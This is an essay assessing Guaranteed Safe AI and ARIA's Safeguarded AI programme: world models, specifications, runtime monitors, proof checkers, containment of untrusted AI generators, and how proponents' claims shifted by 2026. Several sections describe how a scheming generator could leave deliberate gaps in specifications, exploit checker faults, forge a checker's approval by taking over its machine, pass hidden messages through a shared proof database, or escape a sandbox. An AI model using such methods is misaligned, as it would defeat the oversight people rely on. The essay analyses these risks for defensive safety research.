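The tank's certificate assumes that at most 12 units of water flow in each hour, so the proof remains valid even if a storm brings more and the tank overflows. If a storm brings 20 units an hour, the approved release of 8 lets the level rise by 12 units an hour, and the tank overflows after 3 hours and 20 minutes. A shorter storm may do no harm. If the inflow is 12 in all the other hours, one storm hour brings the level to exactly 100 at the end of the eight hours, but a second makes the tank overflow.

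The specification can be inadequate even in good weather. Suppose the channel below the tank floods the surrounding land if it carries more than 10 units an hour. A steady release of 11 units an hour meets the specification and keeps the tank further from overflowing than the approved schedule does, but it floods the land. People can add a condition that no release may exceed 10 units an hour, which the approved schedule meets. However, they must first think of the flooding themselves, because a passed check doesn't reveal that a condition is missing.

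### Models that allow for more than they need to

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that no model is perfect but argues that a sound overapproximation is enough, because the cases it allows only have to include the true one. This deals well with another of Dickson's objections, that a proof would need complete measurements of the starting conditions. If the gauge shows only that the tank contains between 55 and 65 units, the worst-case level after eight hours is 65 + 32 = 97, and the schedule is still safe.

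The same method can cover the storm if the model allows inflows of up to 20. A steady release of 15 units an hour is then enough, because the level after t hours is at most 60 + 5t, which only reaches 100 at the end of the eight hours. But that release floods the land below, and it empties the tank in under five and a half hours if only 4 units an hour flow in. If no release may exceed 10, the level can reach 100 after four hours, so no schedule is safe for the full eight, and the operators learn that their tank is too small for the storms they want to survive. A wider model is more likely to be true of the real tank, but it also excludes more of the useful plans.

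Biology is a much harder case. Hatfield-Dodds said that Tegmark and Omohundro's proofs of safety for DNA synthesisers would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of the genetic material in the human body does. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes the narrower task of guaranteeing that a virus cannot infect a person. This would involve modelling whether any protein that the virus codes for could interact with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. The test is conservative, so it would wrongly reject some helpful gene therapies.

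This reply makes the problem much smaller, because nobody has to simulate a whole body. But a proof that a virus cannot enter human cells would not cover a toxin or a disease of wheat. Overapproximation works when people know which quantities matter but are unsure of their values. It helps little with a mechanism nobody has thought of, because the modellers have no limits to widen.

The defence also cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind to show that a model can leave out fine detail. The robot trained in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was good enough for it to beat most people. Nobody has proved a limit on the simulation's error, so the robot is evidence that rough models can be useful but not that they can support a guarantee. The defence considers its approach best suited to fields with solid science and no chaotic behaviour,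 such as running an electricity grid, and does not recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

A wrong model may do little harm if somebody notices in time. Engineers often add a runtime monitor, a program that compares measurements with the model's predictions while the system runs. Under the approved schedule, the tank should contain at most 64 units after the first hour, but in the storm the gauge would show 72. The monitor would report that the model was wrong, and the operators would have 2 hours and 20 minutes before the tank overflowed.

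*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the black-box simplex architecture, a design that adds an automatic fallback. An advanced controller, such as an AI, normally runs the system, and a simpler, more cautious baseline controller can take over. People have to prove only that the system stays in a condition from which the baseline controller can recover, not that everything the AI does is safe.

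For the tank, let the inflow be anything up to 20 units an hour. The baseline controller releases 20, so the level cannot rise while it is in charge, but it needs up to an hour to take over. The AI releases 8, so the level can rise by at most 12 units an hour under its control. The rule has two parts:

1. Each hour, the monitor reads the level and works out how high it could be after two more hours under the AI.
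2. If the answer is above 100, which happens when the reading is above 76, the monitor calls the baseline controller.

After a reading of 76 or less, the next reading is at most 88. If it is above 76, the baseline controller takes over within the hour, by which time the level is at most 100, and the level stops rising. So although each check looks only two hours ahead, the tank never overflows, however long the AI runs. This is a good answer to Dickson's complaint that guarantees will hold only for short periods.

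The design works in this example because the tank fills slowly, the gauge is accurate and opening the valve undoes the danger. It still depends on a model, since the baseline controller could not handle an inflow of 25 either. The baseline controller would also flood the land below, so whoever chose it needed a complete specification as much as the AI did.

Monitoring is much weaker against irreversible harm. Once a virus has been released or a secret disclosed, there is no safe state to return to. A generator with the goal of causing harm would have reason to choose damage of this kind, or damage that the monitor's instruments don't measure.

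### Assumptions that outsiders can audit

The third reply is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and Guaranteed Safe AI at least writes them down. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* contrasts this with methods such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model on a list of written principles. Anyone can read the principles, but it is unclear how they affect what the model does. The inflow limits of 4 and 12, however, define exactly which situations the tank's proof covers. A hydrologist could compare them with rainfall records, and a farmer who read the specification could ask why it left out the channel.

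This is an advantage that doesn't depend on trusting the AI or its developer. But auditors can judge only the assumptions that somebody wrote down, and the task becomes harder as the list grows. Some assumptions also can't be replaced with proofs. *Igloo* (2020), which presents a method for verifying distributed systems, notes that some of the assumptions behind its guarantees, such as the model of the attacker, "remain and cannot be eliminated through formal proofs". For an untrusted generator, the model of the attacker is a model of what the generator can do, which is what people are unsure about.

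### When an AI helps write the specification

Specifications and world models take skilled people a long time to write, so developers will want AI to help. That AI can make the later proof worthless even if the proof's logic is valid. Suppose it writes that the tank's level must not exceed 100 after eight hours, instead of at any time during them. This sounds much like the original specification, but it allows a schedule that releases nothing for the first seven hours, then 56 units in the eighth. The proof takes one line, since 60 + 96 − 56 = 100. With an inflow of 12 units an hour, the real tank would overflow less than halfway through the eight hours.

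A specification can also be empty, so that everything meets it. Suppose somebody swaps the two inflow limits, and the model now requires the inflow to be at least 12 and at most 4. No number satisfies both. Let R be the set of permitted inflows. The theorem states that

for every r in R, the level stays at or below 100.

Because R is empty, no inflow can make the claim false, so it is true of every schedule, including one that never opens the valve. A checker would correctly accept the proof. Comparing the model with last year's measured inflows would expose the mistake, because the model would exclude all of them.

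*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that AI only assist the human experts, for example by looking for counterexamples likely to surprise them, because the AI might make mistakes or scheme. Scheming calls for more caution. A careless AI leaves gaps in the specification at random, and most later outputs will happen to miss them, but a scheming AI that writes both the specification and the output can leave a gap that lets through the output it intends to submit.

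### How good AI-written specifications are

The quality of a specification is hard to measure because it has to be compared with what somebody meant. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. For example, a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of the 2 or deleting both. A program could be proved correct under either reading and still be wrong for users who meant the other.

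Expert reviewers can also miss gaps in a specification. Lahiri describes a case in which GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required everything in the result to appear in both lists and nothing in it to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would have met both requirements. The specification also needed to require every shared element to appear in the result.

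An automated test found this flaw. It starts from examples of correct behaviour, which the specification should accept. It then changes the outputs to wrong ones, which the specification should reject, and the score is the share of wrong outputs that it does reject. Take the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, whose common elements are 2 and 3, and suppose the test tries four wrong answers:

| Wrong answer | Original specification | Corrected specification |
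|---|---|---|
| empty list | accepts | rejects |
| 2 | accepts | rejects |
| 2, 2 | rejects | rejects |
| 2, 5 | rejects | rejects |

In this invented example, the original scores 50% and the corrected version scores 100%. In the full evaluation, the method found three specifications that the experts had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copy-and-paste errors.

The score is only as good as the choice of wrong answers. Lahiri recommends ones that resemble the mistakes people and AI systems naturally make. This is sensible for honest mistakes, but a hostile generator would choose an error outside that list. Conditions written by language models have also missed most ordinary bugs, catching one in eight in a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. Those models were older, so current systems may well do better.

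Another method, used by a system called TiCoder, is to ask the user. TiCoder has a language model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. That is a large gain from a few questions, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems. The method also assumes that the candidates disagree wherever the user's intention is unclear. A hostile model that wrote all the candidates could hide a point from the user by making them agree on it, because TiCoder would then not ask about it.

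*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on how often a proved program meets the wrong specification. In vericoding, an AI receives a formal specification and writes both the program and the proof. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, of which 3,029 are in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus (a verification tool for the programming language Rust) and 7,141 in Lean. Many came from earlier benchmarks. Language models produced others from English descriptions or by translating from one formal language to another.

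Bursuc and colleagues gave most tasks to nine models from mid-2025, usually with five attempts each, and returned the error messages after each failure. At least one model solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the main set of Lean tasks. The researchers then read a small random sample of the successes by hand, five for each language and source. In that sample, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. So in roughly a quarter of these successes, the AI had proved something other than what people originally intended.

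Where a Dafny specification was weak, the models wrote trivial programs that satisfied it. These programs were correct for the task as written, so a model needs no hostile aims to produce verified code that doesn't do what the specification's writer intended. Bursuc and colleagues also had to block ways of bypassing the task, such as inserting a command that tells the proof checker to assume the goal. They did not let the models edit the specification, because a model could have replaced a hard requirement with one that is always true.

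Provers have been improving quickly. On an older set of 782 Dafny tasks, the best single model's success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in the 2025 tests. But a better prover does not fix a weak specification. If a quarter of the specifications are faulty, proving more programs also produces more valid but misleading proofs. ARIA, a British research agency that funds work on guaranteed safe AI, also says that trust concentrates in specifications.

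### Checking the checker

People also have to trust that the checker rejects false proofs. Designers keep the checker's kernel small so that others can read all of it. The software that searches for proofs can be large and unreliable, because the kernel checks its results. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software, describes attempts to reduce how much people must trust. In 2003 one group tried to find out how small a practical checker for proof-carrying code could be. Others have used one proof system to verify the foundations of another. This helps, but some program has to check that proof too, so people always have to trust at least one program that nobody has proved correct.

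The survey also describes a weakness in how proof systems print and read mathematical statements. A reviewer reads the theorem on screen, and several proof systems could display a different statement from the one the kernel had checked, even if the kernel itself was perfect.

Faulty checkers have already accepted false proofs from AI provers. Such faults matter more when the statements are harder to prove, and those are the statements people would most want an AI's help with. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the statements people submit are false. The generator finds a real proof for 10% of the true ones and a way to exploit the checker for 1% of all statements. About 8% of the accepted statements are then false. If the statements are so hard that the generator can prove only 0.1% of the true ones, almost half of the accepted statements are false.

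A second, independent checker reduces the danger. If only one exploit in a hundred works on both checkers, the share of hard statements that are false falls from almost half to about 8%. The gain depends on how independent the two programs are, because two teams that misread the same rule of Lean's logic could write checkers with the same fault.

The Lean Language Reference recommends stricter checks the less people trust the source of a proof. There are four levels:

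- In everyday work, a blue double check mark beside a theorem shows that the kernel has accepted a proof. The mark assumes that the authors of imported libraries were honest, and it appears even if an earlier result on which the theorem depends is unfinished.
- A command that prints the theorem's axioms reveals unfinished steps anywhere in that chain, as well as any assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.
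- A program called lean4checker runs the stored proofs through the kernel again. This catches code that added a theorem without a check, but the program trusts the format of the stored files, which an attacker could corrupt.
- A program called comparator is for high-risk cases such as competitions with large prizes. People write the statement themselves on a trusted machine. Comparator then builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox and exports it. Outside the sandbox, it runs the kernel and confirms that the proved statement is the one people wrote.

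Comparator uses a sandbox because a Lean file can run code during the build. A malicious file could take over the machine before the kernel examined any proof, and no later check on that machine could be trusted. Operators who accept Lean files from an untrusted generator are therefore also running its programs, so they need to contain the output as well as the generator.

The Lean guidance mentions only the official kernel as comparator's checker, but users can now also run a second kernel called nanoda, according to *Comparator*, the program's page on the Lean package index Reservoir. Even then, people have to trust Lean's logic, comparator's own code, the sandbox and the statement they wrote. In December 2025 Jason Rute wrote on the Lean community's chat forum that Lean had no clear notion of what counts as correct, especially for proofs from a crank or an AI. Comparator offers a fairly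 definite procedure for judging correctness, but it protects only those who use it.

What a checked proof shows about a program must also hold when the program runs on a real machine. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) acknowledges that no proof about a real-world artifact is ever complete and self-contained. Its compiler proof assumes that the proof system is sound, that the processor follows its official description, and that an unverified program correctly joins the compiled code to other software. A separate proof covers the driver itself, and no single theorem yet connects the two proofs.

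### Where verified software has failed

Two studies looked for faults in finished systems with machine-checked proofs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers, which turn source code into processor instructions. They wrote software to generate random programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and they found bugs in every compiler they tested.

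One of these compilers was CompCert, most of which has a formal proof of correctness. Yang and colleagues found six bugs in its unverified front end that made it silently produce wrong code. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's description of a processor left out the maximum size of a number in one instruction. They found no bugs in its verified middle stages after about six years of processor time, while all the other compilers had bugs in their middle stages.

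Later experience fits this pattern. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that none of the known problems were in the verified parts. Most were in the compiler's last step, which prints the processor's instructions as text.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They spent more than eight months searching and found 16 bugs:

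- Eleven affected the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system.
- Three were in the verification tools, and two of these could have led the tools to approve incorrect programs.
- Two were in specifications.

They found no bugs in the verified protocols, even though such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. One crash occurred in code that a tool had generated from a verified program. A verified function ran out of memory when a computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof did not cover memory use.

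The specification bugs are close to what a hostile author would want. One system, IronFleet, correctly ignored duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this safeguard by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider this behaviour part of the property they meant to prove. In another system, a test checked a condition that the previous line had already established, so the test could never fail.

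The sample is small, but together with the compiler results it suggests that proofs work very well where they apply and that faults tend to occur where the proofs' coverage ends. Honest people wrote the software in both cases, and faults of this kind are much more worrying when the author is an adversary.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* argues that people are unlikely to stumble on a fault in a proof checker, overlook it, and believe a false theorem. That is reasonable for human authors who want a true result. Suppose a fault affects one input in a billion. A user who submits a thousand ordinary inputs has about a one in a million chance of meeting it, while an attacker who has found the right input can trigger it every time. One of the 16 bugs was of this type. Honest clients would rarely put a line break into a request, but an attacker would do it on purpose,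 because the server would treat the rest of the text as a new command.

The same evidence suggests concentrating the defence on interface code. The faulty interface code in the distributed systems was typically only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything people had to trust. Careful people could write or review that much themselves, and a suspect generator should not write it. Testing also helps, since tools built by Fonseca and colleagues automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

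One of their methods is to break a program on purpose and see whether it still passes verification. The tank's operators could do the same with schedules. If the gatekeeper accepted a schedule that never opened the valve, they would discover that somebody had swapped the inflow limits. If it also accepted one that released 50 units an hour, they would discover that the specification did not protect the land below.

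## How proponents' claims changed from 2024 to 2026

Some proponents now state these limits more openly than they did in 2024. The best record of the change is the successive versions of the plans that ARIA, a British research agency, has published for its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's founding director, David Dalrymple, was also lead author on the 2024 framework paper on guaranteed safe AI.

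### The 2024 gatekeeper

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the original plan. He argued that tests could not establish that an advanced AI was safe, because users can always try a prompt that no tester thought of. He wanted a guarantee that held in every situation the AI might face. If I is the set of possible starting conditions, the guarantee is

P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p for every C in I

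The plan would adapt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to help experts write the world model and the specification, to search for proofs, and to train a neural network to control something such as an electricity grid. Operators would deploy the controller only if a checker accepted the proof about it. Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper. He also promised much more, describing the gatekeeper as an AI whose job is "to fully understand the real-world interactions and consequences" of another AI.

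The plan required world models to be "audited by teams of humans", because every guarantee would rest on them, and people would review each change to a model or specification. The AI that helped to write these was to be "roughly human-level", but for the rest of the work, including the search for proofs, the plan allowed AI that was "potentially strongly superhuman". This difference makes sense if the only concern is a faulty output, because a checker can reject a bad proof from an AI of any ability, while people might miss a flaw that a much cleverer AI had put into a world model. It makes less sense if the AI can do harm while it searches for proofs. The framework paper, published a few months later, proposed a more cautious limit, keeping its proof-writing AI below human level.

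Dalrymple's example of a specification shows which AI the guarantee would cover. It requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that

somebody comes to harm with the AI controller in charge, and would not have come to harm if the controller had done nothing.

The only AI this condition covers is the controller. The controller could still meet the specification even if the AI that searched for the proof broke into a hospital's computers during the search.

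Shorter descriptions of the programme left out this distinction. In ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), the gatekeeper acts as "a safety guarantee for the AI model or system". On an early programme page, ARIA promised guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Press coverage repeated the comparison. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) described "a probabilistic guarantee that no harm will result from a particular action".

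A careful reading of the thesis shows that the guarantee applied to the controller, but someone who read only these descriptions could easily have concluded that the programme would make powerful AI itself safe. The confusion is understandable because the plan used "AI" for the controller, the system that proved things about it, and the gatekeeper.

### The revised edition and the secure institution

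ARIA later reissued the thesis with the same version number, 1.1, but with some of the wording changed:

| Earlier edition | Later edition |
|---|---|
| "constructing guaranteed safety" (subtitle) | "Constructing safety by design" |
| a workflow "to produce safe AI systems" | a workflow "for safe deployments of AI" |
| "Proof certificates" | "Certificates" |

The new subtitle no longer includes the promise of a guarantee, and "safe deployments" is more accurate than "safe AI systems" because a proof covers a particular use. The third change reflects a broader choice of methods. Dalrymple (2024) wrote in the later edition that it was uncertain whether AI could supply the proofs he wanted. The programme would therefore also accept estimates that are sure to become correct only as computing grows without limit, if developers also trained the system against deliberately difficult cases. This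 admits level 7 on the framework paper's scale, one below the paper's minimum for strong guarantees.

Suppose one in every 10,000 possible inflow patterns at the tank contains a storm that would make it overflow. A program that tries 1,000 patterns at random has about a 90% chance of missing all of these and estimating the risk as zero. A generator that could choose the patterns could avoid them all deliberately. Dalrymple proposes that the checker confirm that the random numbers came from a source anyone can verify. The result then doesn't depend on trusting the generator, but unlike a proof, it can still be wrong by chance.

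The later edition also shows that ARIA considered the generator dangerous. A single institution in the UK would do all the machine-learning work. It would need excellent cybersecurity, strict confidentiality agreements and rules about staff devices to keep the model's weights and most of the concrete technical ideas from leaking. A board would decide what to release, and its sole mission would be to ensure that the expected benefits of AI to society substantially exceeded the risks.

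The stated reason was that success would "substantially facilitate AI misuse". An AI that can meet any specification can also meet a criminal's. Dalrymple's concern here was therefore about people who might obtain the AI. He also wrote about rogue AI, but as a future threat that the programme's verified systems would help defend against. Some of the same precautions would hinder a generator that tried to copy out its own weights, though a confidentiality agreement restrains only the staff. Readers of this edition would have learned that the generator needed guarding, but they could have missed that it might itself try to escape.

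### Ammann's disclaimers and the replies

Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, stated the aim more plainly in early 2025. Her *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the goal as high-security containment. She noted that she was not speaking for everyone who had signed the framework paper, and wrote that the approach does not promise "100% safety" or solve "ambitious alignment", the problem of giving a highly capable AI the right goals.

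Two of her clearest statements are in footnotes. In one, she wrote that these approaches "do not seek to make guarantees about large AI models", which is hard to reconcile with ARIA's earlier phrase about a guarantee for the AI model or system. In the other, she compared the approach to AI control, a field that studies how to get useful work from AI that may be hostile, and wrote that both are "trying to securely contain and use untrusted powerful AI systems". These passages would not have misled a reader about the generator. However, most of the post is about checking what comes out of the container, and much less of it is about how to build one.

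Hatfield-Dodds, the critic who had called formal verification overrated, replied that the case for the approach kept shifting. He said advocates limited it to well-understood fields and excluded natural language when discussing whether it would work, but spoke of the need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when arguing that it was important. He acknowledged that the two arguments often came from different people. He also said that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if people had a guarantee. That goes too far, since a valid proof can rest on a wrong world model and a monitor can detect the error, but it is reasonable to object that the word "guarantee" suggests no such error remains. Another commenter, who works on the approach and regards it as one layer of protection among several, thought the name "guaranteed safe AI" was a misnomer.

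Steve Omohundro and Tegmark had argued in 2023 that people can validate proofs whether or not the AI is aligned, and Omohundro kept to this stronger position in his own comment. He wrote that the AI "can do whatever computations it wants", but that the gatekeeper lets a solution affect the world only if it comes with a valid proof. This again assumes that the computations themselves have no effects. Omohundro also wrote that a complex system without a proof of safety is "very likely to be unsafe", and he agreed that such proofs are unlikely to be practical for today's large models. Together, these statements imply that the generator is very likely to be unsafe.

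He still wanted to rebuild the surrounding infrastructure, as he and Tegmark had proposed. He thought this had become more urgent because small models that can run on a phone might soon be capable of harm, and governments could not control such models by regulating data centres.

He narrowed the claim about DNA synthesis that Hatfield-Dodds had ridiculed. He said a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that an AI could not make the machine produce anything else. He and Tegmark had not meant that a machine would work out which sequences are safe for humans. The narrower claim is much easier to prove because it concerns access to a machine instead of human biology.

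### Why ARIA changed course

In June 2025, ARIA was still looking for an organisation to do the machine-learning work. Its call, listed in DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), offered £18 million to a single founding team or entity. ARIA cancelled the call before choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would "come online soon by default", so a specialised team would add little. He therefore thought ARIA would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants.

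In *Safeguarded AI*, the version 2.0 thesis of May 2026, Ammann reported that the £18 million had gone to the programme's tools for writing and storing models and for checking proofs. By then she was taking over from Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser.

The decision removed both the call and the secure institution from the plan, and version 2.0 proposes no comparable institution for the AI that writes the proofs. Researchers would instead use models that companies train and run. An essay from within ARIA, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, invites teams to use "whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on". ARIA's explanations do not discuss how this change affects generator risk. Companies have their own security measures, and the planned institution might not have done better. But ARIA could have set conditions for an institution it funded, and it has much less influence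 over OpenAI or Anthropic.

Ammann gave a second reason for the change, which was that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The 2024 plan relied on rival powers agreeing to use superhuman AI only within systems that had quantitative safety guarantees, until those systems could protect the world from rogue AI. Dalrymple had modelled this as a game between two players and estimated what caution would cost them. At a discount rate of 5.33% a year, the first ten years of a steady, endless income are worth about 41% of the total. Suppose safe AI earns 16.9% as much as unrestricted AI in those years, and the full amount afterwards. A cautious player then keeps

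0.169 × 0.41 + 0.59 ≈ 0.66

or about two thirds of the value. In the model, giving up the other third can be worthwhile because it reduces the chance of a catastrophic accident. However, a player should be cautious only if the other player is likely to be cautious too. The model assumes that safe design makes an accident less likely, not impossible, so even the 2024 thesis did not treat the method as free of risk.

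In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), released on 12 July, Dalrymple later explained why he no longer expected such an agreement. He cited reports of a large Chinese project to end the country's dependence on chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. He thinks the project undermines an agreement even if it fails, because China's leaders have enough reason to believe it will succeed.

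ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page adds a third reason. The gatekeeper was meant to offer a much safer way to use AI than a general chat service. ARIA had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and it concluded that events had proved this assumption wrong. It cancelled a planned round of funding for uses in the physical world and moved the programme's main focus to cybersecurity.

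None of these reasons is the critics' argument. ARIA did not concede that a generator can do harm before anyone checks its output, or that proofs had turned out to be less useful than it had hoped. Dalrymple said that his confidence in the programme's vision was unchanged. The attack on Hugging Face cannot have prompted the change of direction, which came months earlier. The new plan does fit the critics' view better, but ARIA's decision was not an admission that they were right.

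A gatekeeper can achieve less when anyone can use a powerful model without one, because containing the copy that writes proofs then removes only a small part of the danger from such models. Making important systems harder to attack, which is ARIA's new aim, would help no matter who was running the attacking AI.

### What version 2.0 asks people to trust

Ammann's thesis is more direct about the limits of proof than the 2024 thesis was. As AI takes over more of the proving, she wrote, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The 2024 thesis already required people to audit the world models, so the change is mostly one of emphasis. In her version, the audit is a research problem in its own right, with funding for tools that would help a small team supervise many AI agents, for example by pointing out hidden assumptions.

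She also listed alignment as an open question. The programme assumes that AI can greatly speed up formal methods "without needing to be blindly trusted". But she added that how much help people can get from AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are".

This could be true even if the checker is perfect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project takes 1,000 hours, with 900 spent on proofs and 100 on writing and reviewing the specification. If AI does all the proofs instantly, people still need 100 hours, so the project goes ten times faster. It can't go any faster unless people also let the AI do some of the work on the specification. If they trusted it with half of that work, the project would go twenty times faster than without AI. The checker makes it unnecessary to trust the AI on the proofs but not on the specification, which takes up nearly all of the project's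 time as AI improves.

Read this way, Ammann's sentence is about how useful the AI is, not whether it is dangerous to run, so she concedes less to the critics than she may appear to. In the next sentence she went a little further, writing that the programme would keep asking whether frontier models are likely to remain reasonably steerable through 2030. That question matters for safety as well as productivity, since an AI that people cannot steer might cause harm as well as waste their time.

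Other parts of version 2.0 could still give false assurance. Ammann described a future in which "AI can be trusted to operate in domains" where people now have to supervise every step. In context, the trust would come from guarantees about the code, designs and control systems that the AI produces, but someone who read only that sentence would think the AI itself could be trusted.

The technical plans also raise questions about the AI generator that the thesis does not answer. The checker would run close to the generator, possibly on the same machine, to make the work faster. A generator that took over that machine could forge the checker's approval. Operators could prevent this by repeating the final check on a separate computer.

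The same plans include a shared database in which many agents store proofs, failed attempts and alternative approaches. Each agent would work on its own copy, and the copies would exchange updates. Agents could use the database to pass messages to each other, as provers could with any library they share, but it would keep a history of who added what. Investigators would therefore have a better record than usual, though it would help only if somebody examined it in time.

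### The strong claim in the cybersecurity call

ARIA repeated the stronger claim in the same month. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), its 20 May call for cybersecurity projects, states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a small checker can verify a proof however it was found. This is correct about proofs. It is compatible with Ammann's sentence if "speed" means the speed of finding proofs and "help" includes everything else people want AI to do. But someone who read only the call might think that alignment had stopped mattering for the whole project.

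The call is otherwise careful about what proofs cover. ARIA warned that a specification may be incomplete, that the description of possible attacks may leave some out, and that the trusted parts of a system may fail in use. It therefore planned to pay an independent team to attack the finished systems. Work would proceed in cycles of eight weeks:

- In the first six weeks, teams use AI to build a piece of software and prove that it is secure.
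- In the seventh, the attackers try to break it. They can observe the whole process of development and verification.
- In the eighth, the builders study the results and choose their next target.

This is a sensible test of whether the proved software withstands attack. ARIA asked the attackers to look for ways to break the software, not to examine the AI that wrote it, though they might notice in the records that the AI had misbehaved.

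In the call, ARIA also argued that if people can specify all the ways a system may behave, and prove that it never behaves otherwise, attackers have nothing left to find. It limited this claim to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work only by sending data to a computer. It excluded attacks that deceive staff, exploit bad settings, measure physical signals or corrupt the supply chain (the outside products and services that go into a system), and acknowledged that defenders need other protections against these. ARIA estimated that pure cyber accounts for only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. An untrusted AI that writes security software is part of the supply chain, so an attack by that AI would fall partly outside the claim.

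ARIA eventually gave £22 million to eight projects, which it says range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The containment work is closer to what the critics have asked for than anything in the 2024 thesis, because a proof about a container can apply while the AI is running. ARIA presents this work as a contribution to cybersecurity, not as a response to the critics.

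### Dalrymple's view in July 2026

Dalrymple now describes the programme more narrowly and more accurately than ARIA's launch material did. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said the idea was to take an AI that is not safe and treat it "kind of like uranium", inside a vessel that lets people use it, rather than to prove that some AI is safe. The AI would work in a container and produce software, perhaps including small neural networks, together with proofs. People would take out only what had passed the check.

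He was more confident about the container than the evidence justifies. He called boxing "the easy part" and said it was possible to build containers that even a superintelligence could not escape for another 20 or 30 years. He acknowledged that companies cannot yet reach the highest security level defined by the research organisation RAND, but he expected competition and espionage to push them to it within a few years. The interview came out four days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. The attack shows that companies were running capable agents in much weaker containers than he had in mind. It does not refute his forecast, because OpenAI's sandboxes were far below RAND's highest level.

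He thinks the hard part is getting useful work out of an AI that people cannot safely talk to. He would give it only problems with a single correct answer, using a ranked list of perhaps 50 tiebreakers to make the answer unique. For a protective mask that meets the requirements, the tiebreakers might be the smoothest shape, then the most even curvature. He guessed that tasks of this kind generate between 5% and 12% of GDP. He offered no method for the estimate, but it suggests how much people would have to give up to use AI in the way he considers safe.

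He no longer expects the world to accept that restriction. In 2022 he estimated that the research would take five to ten years, but he now thinks it would already have to be ready to prevent the deployment of dangerous superintelligence. He expects some rogue AI, but also much aligned AI. The proof tools would help the aligned systems build reliable software, and would help them cooperate against the rogue ones by letting them prove things to one another.

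In 2024, proofs were supposed to let people use an AI without knowing whether it was aligned. In Dalrymple's new plan, an AI can still check a proof without trusting the proof's author, but the defence works only if enough of the AIs are already aligned.

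## Whether the remaining problems are easier than alignment

Dalrymple's current plan relies on aligned AI. The earlier proposals appealed largely because they seemed to avoid the alignment problem, or to replace it with several smaller ones. Whether replacing it helps depends on how hard the smaller problems are and how much harder they get as the generator becomes more capable.

### The proposed exchange

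Alignment, in the ambitious sense, means giving an AI aims that lead it to act well in every situation, including situations nobody foresaw. Developers have to do this by training a network whose inner workings they mostly can't read. Proponents of checked outputs would replace this task with four others:

- isolate the AI, so that it affects the world only through outputs that have passed the check
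- specify what counts as safe in one field of use
- validate one world model for that field
- make sure that one small checker is sound.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes this as "safety engineering applied to ASL-4 AI". Specifying safety for one field is a much smaller task than describing human values, because people only have to say which states the system must never enter. They can state separately what it should achieve, which makes this a "reach-avoid problem". For the tank, the requirements are that the level never exceeds 100 (avoid) and that at least 20 units remain for the town after eight hours (reach), with no reference to the AI's goals. The approved release of 8 units an hour meets both requirements, leaving 28 units even if only 4 flow in each hour.

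Four small problems can still be harder than one large one, because all four solutions have to work. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers have a 50% chance of aligning an AI. If the four tasks succeed or fail independently, each needs about an 84% chance of success for the method to match those odds, since 0.84^4 is about 0.5. At 90% each, the method has about a 66% chance of working.

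Proponents' argument that people can test and repair each solution separately is stronger than their argument about the size of the tasks. People can compare a world model with measurements, but nobody has a comparable test of how an AI would behave in circumstances no one has imagined. They can also reuse a world model and specification with the next AI, whereas they may have to align each new system afresh.

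### The limits of the claim

Ammann intends this exchange for AI systems that are too dangerous to deal with directly because they could greatly help criminals, manipulate the people who talk to them, or escape and copy themselves. She excludes systems able to "discover and exploit new physical principles" through computation alone.

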